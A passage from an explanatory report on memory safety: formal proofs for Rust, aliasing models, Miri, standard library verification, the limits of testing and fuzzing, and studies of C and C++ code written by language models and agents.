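2. When a complete program is safe in this sense, no execution of it gets stuck. It never makes an invalid memory access and never has a data race.
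3. Each library that uses unsafe code has its own proof obligation: someone must show that its functions fit the meanings of their signatures.

Jung and colleagues proved the first two parts once for the whole language, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They also proved the third part for λRust versions of several important libraries, including `Rc`, `Arc`, `RefCell`, `Mutex` and the function that starts a thread.

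`Mutex` shows what such an obligation involves. In the proof, the thread that locks a shared mutex holds the right to use its data, and the mutex stores that right while it is unlocked. The proof must show that taking the lock changes the mutex's state and transfers the right in one indivisible step, and that releasing the lock returns the right. It must also cover programs that never release the lock, since safe Rust allows a program to leak its hold on it. A thread therefore only borrows the data, and the borrow ends automatically when the program stops sharing the mutex.

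The proof is designed so that people can add libraries without redoing the rest. If every piece of unsafe code in a λRust program sits in a library with its own proof, the whole program is safe, however those libraries are combined. This matters because past bugs in Rust have come from combining libraries that each seemed safe alone. The work also exposed a bug in the standard library, since fixed, involving the type that represents a held lock.

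### What the model leaves out

λRust is a realistic subset of Rust, but several omissions matter for real programs:

- **Relaxed atomic operations.** These are faster, weaker ways for threads to update shared numbers. The real `Arc` uses them for its count, while the verified version uses only the strongest kind.
- **Trait objects.** A program learns the exact type of such a value only at run time, and Jung and colleagues warn that they can interact badly with lifetimes.
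- **Unwinding.** After a panic, Rust releases values while some of them may be half updated.
- **Automatic destruction.** The authors proved that the verified libraries release their values safely, but they did not model the compiler's own insertion of those releases.

The model's language also lacks generic functions, although the library proofs hold for every type a library might contain. `Vec` would fit the model but had not been implemented.

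Applying the proof to compiled programs also assumes that the compiler is correct. RustBelt is a proof about a set of rules, and the actual compiler, `rustc`, is a large program that could apply them wrongly or translate a correct program into faulty machine code. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) provides a proved implementation of the newer checking algorithm, but the rest of the compiler must still be trusted.

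### Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows

The proof also depends on what counts as undefined behaviour, and for unsafe code that is still partly open. The trouble comes from optimisation. Villani and colleagues give this example:

```rust
fn write_both(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 13;
    *y = 20;
    *x
}
```

In safe Rust, two exclusive references cannot point to the same number, so the compiler could skip the last read and return 13. But unsafe code can convert one raw pointer into two exclusive references and pass both to `write_both`. The function returns 20 without the optimisation and 13 with it. Rust's designers want to keep the optimisation, so they need a rule that makes the caller's code undefined behaviour. The rule must still allow all safe code and as much sensible unsafe code as possible.

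*Stacked Borrows* (Jung, Dang and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping a stack of permitted references for each memory location. A new reference goes on top of the one it was made from. Using the older reference again removes the newer one from the stack, and any later use of the newer one is undefined behaviour. The researchers ran much of the standard library's test suite under these rules. Most tests passed, and Rust's developers accepted almost all the violations as bugs and fixed them.

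Stacked Borrows is too strict in some places. It allows reading through a newer exclusive reference and then an older one, but the opposite order is undefined behaviour, so a compiler cannot freely swap two neighbouring reads. It also forbids using a pointer to an array's first element to reach the other elements, which programmers coming from C routinely do.

Tree Borrows replaces the stack with a tree, in which each reference is a child of the one it came from and has a state that changes as the program runs. In the `write_both` example, `x` and `y` are both children of the same raw pointer:

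1. Both start as reserved, which means that they may become writable.
2. Writing 13 through `x` makes `x` unique and disables `y`.
3. Writing 20 through `y` uses a disabled reference, which is undefined behaviour.

Villani and colleagues tested Stacked Borrows and Tree Borrows on the 30,000 most downloaded Rust libraries, and Tree Borrows rejected 54% fewer test cases. They also proved that Tree Borrows permits most of the optimisations that Stacked Borrows does, and that it permits reordering neighbouring reads, which Stacked Borrows does not. It does not permit some optimisations that insert a write before the original program's first write.

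Neither model is official yet, and RustBelt predates both. The `write_both` caller is well defined on RustBelt's abstract machine, so a library could satisfy its RustBelt obligation and still break the aliasing rules. In 2020 Jung, Dang and colleagues had not yet shown that the RustBelt proofs hold under the stricter rules, and left this to future work. Tree Borrows, which appeared in 2025, also relied on a well-tested but unproven conjecture that every program the borrow checker accepts obeys its rules. Tools for proving unsafe code correct one function at a time have a similar gap. *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* (2026) calls RefinedRust, Verus and Gillian-Rust unsound because they ignore the aliasing rules, and reports that a logic for Tree Borrows is in development.

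### Miri

Programmers who write unsafe code mostly test it, and their main tool is Miri, an interpreter that runs Rust programs on an abstract machine instead of directly on the processor. Miri records which bytes the program has initialised, which block of memory each pointer came from, and the Stacked or Tree Borrows state, and it checks at each step whether the operation is allowed.

Miri catches errors that sanitizers miss. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes the address of `x` by arithmetic on a pointer to `y`, then writes to that address. The address is right and the memory is live, but the compiler assumes that a pointer derived from `y` never touches `x`, so the program misbehaves in an optimised build. Miri reports the write as an error.

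Miri finds all undefined behaviour in a run if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same run. Here "undefined" means what today's compiler treats as undefined, because Rust has not yet settled its definition, as Ralf Jung notes in *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025). Miri is less reliable on programs with threads. When Jung, Kimock and colleagues ran a small program with a data race under many random schedules, Miri caught the race in about 90% of runs. It caught a subtler ordering error in about 25%. Miri can also be combined with a tool called GenMC to enumerate every behaviour of a threaded program that has no unbounded loops, but this is experimental and still slow.

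The researchers also ran Miri on the test suites of about 100,000 Rust libraries, of which 59,136 built and had tests:

| Result | Libraries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 30,651 | 51.8% |
| Undefined behaviour found | 4,595 | 7.8% |
| Used something Miri does not support, such as a C library | 12,853 | 21.7% |
| Other failures and timeouts | 11,037 | 18.7% |

Undefined behaviour often does no visible harm in a given build, so the 4,595 cases are not all exploitable. But they show that programmers who write unsafe code fairly often fail to meet their obligations, and a program written only in safe code inherits the errors of the libraries it calls.

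Miri took 3,000 to 7,000 times as long as the compiled program on a simple benchmark, which is too slow for typical fuzzing. One of the Rust Project's goals for 2026 is *BorrowSanitizer*, a compiler-based tool that would look for aliasing errors faster, including errors that involve calls into C.

### The state of the specification

A proof that a program has no undefined behaviour depends on how undefined behaviour is defined. Cook and colleagues point out that Rust has no ratified formal specification and that a later change to the definition could invalidate proofs that hold today.

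The Rust Project's two main documents are the Rust Reference, which describes the language and is the closest thing to an official specification, and the FLS, a more rigidly structured description that the company Ferrous Systems wrote to qualify a Rust compiler for safety-critical work. The project took over the FLS in 2025 without changing the status of the Reference (Rust Blog, *Adopting the FLS*, 2025), and it does not intend the FLS to be the normative specification (Rust Project, *FLS Background*). For 2026 the project aims to publish an FLS update within six weeks of each stable release. It is also working on expanding the Reference and adding borrow checking to a formal model of the language, according to a May progress report (Rust Blog, 2026).

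C has had an official standard for decades, but Jung (2025) cautions that the standard can be far from what programmers expect and what compilers do.

### Verifying the standard library

Almost every Rust program relies on the standard library, which has about 7,500 unsafe functions and 3,000 safe ones that contain unsafe code. Since November 2024, an open contest has offered cash rewards for proofs that these functions are free of undefined behaviour.

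Most of the proofs use Kani, which checks a function on symbolic inputs that stand for all possible values at once. Contributors hand-wrote 725 of the small programs that set up these checks, but then progress stalled, so Cook and colleagues built Autoharness to generate them automatically. Autoharness could generate checks for 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions, and 11,970 passed, about 35% of all the functions.

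Most of the passes are for safe functions, where a pass means that no input can trigger the errors Kani checks for, even in the unsafe code that the function calls. But 622 are for unsafe functions whose safety conditions nobody has written down formally. Cook and colleagues treat those passes only as candidates for human review, because Kani may not check for the danger that made the author mark the function `unsafe`. Across automatic and manual work, 989 functions have the strongest result, a proof that they satisfy a formal statement of what they require and guarantee.

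Some of the hardest code has proofs too. Contributors used another tool, VeriFast, to prove that 19 functions of the library's doubly linked list are safe for lists of any length and for any caller that obeys the type rules, but VeriFast doesn't yet check all the aliasing rules.

The verification has large gaps. Kani does not check aliasing or data races. Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions, which can work with many types. Vectors, strings and reference-counted pointers have partial coverage or none, and nobody has submitted an accepted solution for `Arc` or the atomic types. The verification tools are also unverified.

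The campaign has so far found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests and Miri. The result is evidence in favour of heavy testing, since after years of it the provers found no such error in the functions they covered. But those functions are mostly the easier ones, and the checks omit data races, which are among the errors tests are worst at catching.

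## What passing tests and fuzzing can establish

A passing test shows that one build of a program behaved acceptably in one run. Any claim beyond that is an inference about other runs or builds.

### Too many cases to try

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could be sure that the multiplication circuit in his university's computer always multiplied two 27-bit integers correctly. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and he calculated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

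The computer would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer who writes `a * b` can ignore the particular numbers only if every product is right. Similarly, code that reads through a pointer relies on the pointer being valid in whatever state the program has reached.

The test in Dijkstra's example is now feasible. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish it in about seven months, and a thousand such processors would need five hours. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by running it on all of them. That is practical for a C function that takes one 32-bit number and keeps no state between calls. But testing a 64-bit multiplier on every input would take about 10^22 years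 at a billion multiplications a second, and a program that reads files has far more possible inputs. Threads add more cases to test, since two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

In another essay, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra doubted that "automatic test case generators" would help. Fuzzers are such generators, and they have found tens of thousands of bugs, so he underestimated how useful they would be for finding errors. But his argument was about being sure that no errors remain, and that argument still holds. The only way he saw to be sure was to use a program's internal structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must too. A type checker does a limited version of this automatically.

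Both essays also calculate that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. This matters more when models write code in bulk. A program of 1,000 functions, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has a 37% chance of having no errors. The formula assumes errors are independent, and many errors are harmless.

### What a checker can decide

A static analyser examines a program's source code without running it, so the number of possible inputs does not limit it directly. But Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits what any such analyser can do. For any property of what programs do when they run, if some programs have it and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

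Memory safety is such a property, and a short program shows why it is undecidable:

```c
int main(void) {
    search();        /* may run forever */
    int a[10];
    a[10] = 1;       /* out of bounds */
}
```

Suppose a program calls `search`, which never misuses memory, and then misuses memory once `search` finishes. The program is memory-safe exactly when `search` never finishes, so a perfect memory-safety checker could tell whether any given `search` finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. These proofs assume unlimited memory, while a real computer has only finitely many states. But a single kilobyte can hold 2^8192 different patterns, too many for a checker to try one by one.

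Every checker therefore has to miss some errors, reject some safe programs, or sometimes give no answer. The Rust compiler rejects some safe programs, including the one whose growable array still had room for another element. Most analysers for C miss errors instead, because programmers stop reading a tool's reports when too many are false alarms. Proof tools often run out of time before giving an answer.

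Aliasing makes the problem especially hard in C. An analyser may need to know whether two pointers can lead to the same memory in some run, or whether they do so in every run. William Landi proved in 1992 that no algorithm can answer either question exactly for languages with `if` statements, loops, heap memory and recursive structures such as linked lists. Ramalingam gave simpler proofs in *The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994). For the second question, no procedure can confirm every true case, even with unlimited time.

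The practical consequence shows up in very ordinary C:

```c
void finish(struct job *a, struct job *b) {
    free(a);
    b->done = 1;
}
```

This function is safe unless `a` and `b` are the same pointer. To rule that out, an analyser has to trace both pointers back from every call to the function, which may lead into libraries whose source it does not have. If it cannot determine whether they are the same, it must risk either a false alarm or missing an error.

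In Rust, the corresponding function would take ownership of `a` and an exclusive reference to `b`, and no safe caller could pass the same job for both. The compiler checks whether the program follows the borrowing rules, which an algorithm can decide, so it does not have to solve the general aliasing problem.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Testers mostly check unannotated C by running it, and fuzzers run it more often than any other tool. The largest fuzzing effort is OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests over 1,000 open-source projects. According to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), OSS-Fuzz has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016.

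Random bytes alone would be nearly useless against a program that reads, say, PDF files, because it would reject almost all of them at the first check. Coverage-guided fuzzers avoid this by keeping every input that gets somewhere new:

1. A programmer writes a harness, a short function that passes a block of bytes to the code under test, and supplies a few sample inputs.
2. The compiler adds a counter to each edge, which is a jump from one block of instructions to another.
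3. The fuzzer picks an input from its queue and changes it, for example by flipping bits, overwriting numbers, or joining pieces of two inputs.
4. It runs the program on the result and reads the counters.
5. If the run crossed a new edge, or crossed a known one a markedly different number of times, the fuzzer adds the input to the queue. The fuzzer AFL groups the counts into ranges, so a change from one crossing to two is new, but a change from 40 to 41 is not.
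6. If the program crashed or a sanitizer reported an error, the fuzzer saves the input for the programmer.

The fuzzer repeats steps 3 to 6, often for weeks. Each saved input becomes a starting point for others, so the search can get through a series of checks one by one that no random input would pass all at once. According to *Technical Details*, part of the documentation for AFL++, a widely used fuzzer descended from AFL, the queue usually holds 1,000 to 10,000 inputs. Only 10% to 30% of them are there because of new edges, and the rest because of changed counts.

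Language models can extend fuzzing. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of model-driven agents that search C and C++ projects for vulnerabilities. The system runs on top of OSS-Fuzz, partly because it is easy to add harnesses that target particular functions.

### Guessing the right value

Suppose a program has an error behind the test `if (x == 0x7A3F91C4)`, where `x` is a 32-bit number from the input. A blind search has up to 2^32 values to try, which takes up to about 72 minutes at one million runs a second. For a 64-bit number, it would take up to about 585,000 years. A more usual speed for one processor is 1,000 runs a second, and at that speed even the 32-bit search could take 50 days.

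Ordinary coverage guidance doesn't help here, because a guess with three of the four bytes right takes the same path as a guess with none right. It does help if the program compares one byte at a time, because each correct byte reaches a new edge, and the fuzzer saves that input and moves on to the next byte. It then has at most 256 values to try for each byte, or 2,048 for a 64-bit number. Even a fuzzer that picks both the position and the value at random in a 1,000-byte file needs only about two million runs on average, or two seconds.

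A compiler can rewrite large comparisons into this form. In *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a programmer known as laf-intel announced a tool that does this for AFL and also breaks up text comparisons and `switch` statements. AFL++ includes these transformations but leaves them off by default, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*.

*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach to the same obstacle. Because numbers from an input often reach a comparison unchanged, the fuzzer can record both sides of the comparison, find one of them in the input, and overwrite it with the other. This often gets the whole value right at once, without any splitting.

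Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number stored in a file. The program recalculates it from the rest of the file and rejects the file if the two numbers differ, so almost any change leads to rejection. When comparison-based techniques fail, testers usually remove the check from the code before fuzzing. They have to remove checks of cryptographic signatures, because a fuzzer cannot forge a signature.

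### Covered code and untested states

Coverage is a useful guide. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research that found a strong positive correlation between the code a fuzzer covers and the bugs it finds. But running a line is different from running it in every state the program can be in:

```c
void handle(struct conn *c, const char *msg) {
    if (msg[0] == 'c') free(c->buf);     /* close */
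    if (msg[1] == 'w') c->buf[0] = 1;    /* write */
}
```

The messages `c-` and `-w` together run every line and take every branch both ways, and neither causes an error. The message `cw` frees the buffer and then writes to it. A fuzzer would soon find this bug by chance, since it depends on only two bytes. In a program with 30 such `if` statements, two tests can take every branch both ways, but there are more than a billion combinations of branches. If one combination causes an error, the edge counters may not show the fuzzer that it is getting closer.

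GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that two runs can also cross the same edges in a different order and leave the program in very different states. AFL++ can optionally record what ran just before each edge, which separates some of those runs. This multiplies the number of things to cover, and the article describes anything above 60% on this measure as a very good result, compared with a target of 90% for plain edges.

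Some errors occur only at a single value that the program never compares with anything. In the article's example, a web server divides by `FRAME_SIZE * 2 - r.padding`, where the client chooses the padding. The fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without a crash, but a padding of exactly 4,312 makes the divisor zero and can crash the server. Comparison splitting would not find this error because the code has no comparison to split. One Clang option traces the values in divisions, but it cannot target a particular variable. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg, described in a later section, also survived in code that fuzzers had run many times.

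Other errors need large inputs or long running times, which fuzzers exclude for speed. AFL limits inputs to 1 MB by default, while one flaw in the XML library libxml2 needed more than 2 GB. Fuzzers also stop slow runs, often after a few milliseconds. The PDF library Poppler kept 32-bit counts of the pointers to its objects, and an attacker who raised a count 2^32 times could return it to zero and cause a use-after-free. The demonstration took 12 hours, which made an attack unrealistic, but GitHub notes that many vulnerabilities need at least a few seconds to trigger, and fuzzers miss those too.

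A project can also be fuzzed while much of its code never runs. GStreamer, a media library, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when the same researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, and its two active fuzzers covered about 19% of the code. Models could write better harnesses to cover more of it. But a tester can't tell how much more there is to cover, because, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage*, no method can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable. If a fuzzer stops at 60% coverage, the other 40% may be code it missed or code that can never run.

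### How much a clean record says

A long run of random tests without failures limits how high a program's failure rate is likely to be. Suppose each randomly chosen input makes the program fail with probability p. The chance that n such inputs all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a billion clean runs, that limit is about three in a billion.

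The rule applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and real users send different ones. Even at that rate, a service with a billion requests a day could still fail three times daily. The rule does not hold against an attacker, who chooses the input. If an error needs one particular 64-bit value, a billion random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who has read the source code can send that value on the first attempt.

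In a 2023 talk for Never Work in Theory, the fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme acknowledged that blind fuzzing can never prove the absence of errors. Testers can still estimate the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug. His *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecology. Just as an ecologist who keeps catching new species has probably missed many more, a fuzzer that keeps reaching new parts of a program has probably missed some. Böhme uses the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reaches something new, as an upper limit on the residual risk. In one campaign, that limit was still about one in 50 million after 100 hours.

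The classic estimate of this probability comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and the Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* shows how to apply it to a fuzzing campaign that has found no vulnerabilities. A tester counts the program parts that exactly one run has reached and divides by the number of runs. One rare input can inflate this count by reaching hundreds of parts at once, because each leads to the next. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the runs that reached a part no other run did, so parts found together count once.

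They tested the idea on eight widely used programs. For each campaign, they checked how many runs reached new code when they let the fuzzer make as many runs again. These are the figures from one campaign on the font library FreeType, with coverage guidance switched off:

| Time fuzzed | Good and Turing's prediction | Lee and Böhme's prediction | Runs that reached new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
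| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

The new estimate is very accurate here, and it was closer than the old one on all eight programs. But it overstates the risk of an actual bug, because most new code contains none. On four programs with known bugs, it was roughly 40 to 350 times too high. Overestimating the risk wastes a tester's time but doesn't make a program seem safer than it is.

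Coverage guidance makes the remaining risk harder to estimate, because each input added to the queue changes what the fuzzer will try next. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme and Liyanage, 2021) found that estimators designed for blind fuzzing seriously understate the risk for guided fuzzing. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer. Lee and Böhme found that one existing estimator for guided fuzzing was at least 100 times too low on every program they tested. Their own estimator was about 30 times too high on average.

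These estimates measure the chance of reaching new code, so they bound the risk only from bugs that come with new coverage. Better arithmetic would not change this. The estimates don't account for the padding value of 4,312, which sends the web server down a path it has already taken thousands of times.

Adding machines to a fuzzing campaign has diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four processor-years of fuzzing on nearly 300 programs. They estimated that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional bug within a fixed time would require multiplying the number of machines again. These estimates rescale the timings of real campaigns and assume that machines can cooperate without overhead, so the number of machines needed in practice is probably higher.

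This is partly good news for defenders. In the paper's illustration, Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs with 2.5 million. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer on five million machines for the same month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. But the law applies only to one fuzzer with one setup. An attacker who writes a different harness, or has a model read the source code, may quickly find bugs that the original fuzzer would have needed millions of machines to reach.

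### Noticing an error when it happens

In C, a run with a memory error often shows no visible failure, contrary to what we have assumed so far. As in the growable array, a read through a stale pointer can return the old, correct value, and the test then passes.

AddressSanitizer solves much of this problem. It keeps a map of which bytes the program may use, and the compiler adds a check of that map before almost every read and write. It also puts gaps between objects that the program may not access, and delays the reuse of freed blocks. It reliably catches small overruns, double frees and most uses of recently freed memory. Programs typically run at about half speed, which is fast enough for fuzzing.

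Its map shows whether a byte belongs to some live object, but not whether a given pointer has the right to reach that object. Some errors get past it for that reason:

- An index far beyond the end of an array can jump over the gap and land in another live object.
- A stale pointer becomes undetectable once the program has reused the block, because the memory is live again. By default AddressSanitizer holds back 256 MB of freed memory, so a program that allocates heavily can get there within one run.
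- An overrun inside a single object never leaves live memory.

Here is an example of the last case:

```c
struct user { char name[8]; int is_admin; };

void set_char(struct user *u, size_t i, char c) {
    u->name[i] = c;
}
```

Calling `set_char` with `i` equal to 8 writes into `is_admin` and may turn an ordinary user into an administrator. AddressSanitizer does not report this write. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can catch it here because `name` is declared as an array of eight elements, but not if the function receives `name` as a plain `char *`, which carries no length.

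AddressSanitizer also does not check for data races or reads of memory that the program never initialised. ThreadSanitizer and MemorySanitizer do, but each needs its own build, so a thorough tester has to run the whole campaign several times. All three do little checking of library code that the tester did not recompile.

### One build does not vouch for another

The compiler can also change what a faulty program does. C compilers normally assume that pointers to unrelated types, such as `int` and `float`, do not lead to the same memory. A program that breaks this rule has undefined behaviour:

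```c
#include <stdio.h>

int reset(int *i, float *f) {
    *i = 1;
    *f = 0.0f;          /* sets all 32 bits to zero */
    return *i;
}

int main(void) {
    int x = 0;
    printf("%d\n", reset(&x, (float *)&x));
}
```

Both pointers point to `x`. Without optimisation, the program stores 1, overwrites it with zero bits, reads `x` again and prints 0. At `-O2`, GCC and Clang assume that the write through `f` cannot change `*i`, so they skip the last read and the program prints 1. A test that expects 0 therefore passes in the unoptimised build and fails in the optimised one. The problem is similar to `write_both` in unsafe Rust, except that ordinary C code can cause it without any marker like `unsafe`.

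AddressSanitizer reports no error in either build because every access stays within the four live bytes of `x`. Clang's newer TypeSanitizer checks for this kind of error. A programmer can avoid the problem by copying the bytes with `memcpy`, or can turn off the compiler's assumption with `-fno-strict-aliasing`, as the Linux kernel does.

Builds differ in more than optimisation level. A new compiler version may start to exploit undefined behaviour that earlier versions left alone, and a program may behave differently on a processor where `char` is unsigned. A sanitizer build contains different code from the build users receive and leaves different gaps between objects. Projects that test heavily therefore fuzz several builds, including the one they ship. Testing the shipped build can also expose compiler bugs, which the Rust compiler's checks on source code would miss.

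## Experiments on C and C++ written by language models

The more memory errors models write, the more testing has to catch. Several research groups have measured the error rate by giving models programming tasks and checking the code with different tools. Most of them used models far behind the best of late 2026, so the rates they found are probably too high for current models. Their findings about the checking tools should stay accurate for longer.

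### The same tasks, written by models and by people

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, built a collection called VULBENCH-CPP from 8,918 C++ programs that attempt 851 programming-contest tasks. Three models that anyone can download (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, with three attempts per task, and people wrote the other 1,695. Each program went through four kinds of check:

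- functional tests, where the task came with public test inputs
- two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy
- AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, on the same test inputs
- ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which turns a program into logical formulas and searches all inputs for an error, but follows each loop for only ten rounds

| Check | Models' programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
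|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 34% to 46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 28% to 34%, depending on the model | 59% |
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs it could decide) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Most of cppcheck's findings concern code quality, such as unused values, and longer programs collect more of them, so static analysis alone would misleadingly suggest that these models write C++ at least as safely as people do. The sanitizers report errors that happen when a program runs, and they flagged the models' programs 3.6 times as often as the human ones. Part of that gap comes from programs that were wrong, since only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, against 75% of the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the share of tests passed, a model's program still had about twice the odds of a sanitizer report (odds ratio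 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

The most common of these reports, signed integer overflow, is not a memory error. It occurred in 5.05 of every 100 compiled programs by models and 0.66 of every 100 by people. Heap buffer overflows, which are memory errors, occurred in 2.39 of every 100 programs by models and 0.24 of every 100 by people. Out-of-bounds reads were more common in the human code, at 1.20 per 100 programs against 0.78 for the models. Use-after-free hardly occurred in either group, probably because short contest programs seldom release memory by hand. The study therefore provides little evidence about the kind of error that ownership rules are best at preventing.

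The tools also flagged largely different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120, or 7% of all flagged programs. One reason is that ESBMC assumes a program may receive any input, including numbers that the contest rules exclude. In one program, it found an overflow that occurs only if the user enters the most negative possible integer. On the other hand, ESBMC passed a program whose counter overflowed after more than two billion loop iterations, because it had examined only ten. It ran out of time or failed on most of the programs that only the sanitizers flagged.

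One result supports relying on tests. Among programs that passed all their tests, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 (1.8%) written by models and 27 of 748 (3.6%) written by humans. But the models' working programs were a small group, perhaps on the easier tasks, and the sanitizers checked the programs only on the same test inputs, without any fuzzing.

### Asking for secure code, and repairing what comes out

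In one experiment, telling models to write secure code did not consistently reduce the number of types of weakness found in their C and C++. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, gave ten models 84 prompts, each designed around a known type of weakness in those languages. Each model answered the prompts once as "a helpful assistant" and once under an instruction to write secure code. The static analyser CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in the ordinary code and 29 in the code written under the security instruction. Another analyser, Snyk Code, found 10 in the ordinary code and 12 in the code written under the security instruction.

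Counting types doesn't show how often each one occurs, and results varied widely between models. With the security instruction, CodeQL's figure for buffer copies without a size check fell from 9 to 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but rose from 7 to 15 for CodeGemma. It fell from 6 to 0 for Llama 2, but with that instruction Llama 2 produced code for only 62 of the 84 prompts. These models are now very old, and a later experiment found that newer ones respond to such instructions much better.

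Repair is more promising. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, had two small models attempt 5,000 C tasks. Their system compiled each program, ran CodeQL on it, and sent the findings back to the model along with advice drawn from earlier repairs. The model had up to three further attempts, and the system kept the best one. These are the results for CodeLlama 7B:

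| | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 45.6% | 27.5% |
| Compiled, but CodeQL found security defects | 48.5% | 19.3% |
| Compiled with no such finding | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Total CodeQL findings fell from 15,088 to 2,463, a large reduction for a procedure that takes little effort. However, the most common finding was a missing check on whether an input function such as `scanf` had succeeded, which is often not a memory error. CodeQL also guided the repairs as well as measuring the outcome, so a repair that removed the warning without fixing the fault would count as a success.

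*The Reliability Gap* (Jarrin, Antonie and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested 1,195 C programs that four models wrote for exercises on pointers, heap memory and data structures. Most compiled, but they often leaked heap memory or hung when run. Leaks do not violate memory safety, but C programmers avoid them by keeping track of which code must free each block, and they need the same information to avoid freeing a block twice.

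In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos classified 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that had failed to compile or failed while running. They found that the code often lacked basic checks on input and memory, such as a limit on how much to read. Their collection leaves out the most dangerous cases, in which a program writes out of bounds and still prints the right answer.

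### Agents working in real projects

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 105 tasks drawn from 41 real C and C++ projects rather than contest exercises. Each task is based on a memory-related vulnerability that a person introduced. The researchers found the change responsible, gave an agent the project as it stood just before that change, and asked it to add the same feature. They then ran the project's tests, tried an input known to trigger the original error, and scanned the new code with a static analyser.

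The best agent, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 46.7% of the tasks. About half of that code failed at least one of the two security checks, so the agent wrote code that worked and passed both checks for 23.8% of the tasks. Some of the failures were only warnings from the static analyser, and about half of the warnings in a sample the researchers examined were false alarms.

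The study closest to the current frontier is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which tested six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 150 scenarios in seven languages. Each scenario began with a real vulnerability. The researchers removed the affected functions, the files that contained them, or a larger part of the project, up to about 8,000 lines. The agent had to rewrite the missing code from a specification that never mentioned security. It could build, run and test the project, but it could not see the final tests, some of which replayed an attack.

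Twenty-four scenarios involved memory safety, 21 of them in C or C++. With three sizes of task and six agents, that makes 432 attempts. The code worked in 77.5% of them, and it both worked and withstood the attack in 34.3%. In other words, 44.2% of the working versions were free of the flaw. That was the best result for any family of weakness in the benchmark, and the rates varied by type:

| Type of flaw | Scenarios | Working versions without the flaw |
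|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 3 | 80.5% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 3 | 52.2% |
| Null pointer access | 6 | 42.2% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 6 | 39.3% |
| Integer overflow | 4 | 36.7% |
| Other buffer errors | 2 | 15.6% |

Agents did best on use-after-free, which many C programmers consider the hardest to avoid, though three scenarios are too few to establish much.

These rates don't apply to ordinary code. The researchers chose places where a person had already made a mistake, and favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes. Some models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, which is less likely in a new program. On the other hand, a version passed if it withstood the known attack, even though it might still contain other memory errors.

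One scenario came from libheif, an image library written in C++. An image in a file may refer to another image, and the missing function had to follow those references to find the original. A malformed file can have an empty list of references, so the function must check for that before it reads the first one. Five models wrote the check. GPT-5.6-Sol did not, and its version crashed on every malformed image in the security tests. Its code had the same shape as the original vulnerable function. (In safe Rust, the same slip would have caused a panic instead of an invalid read.)

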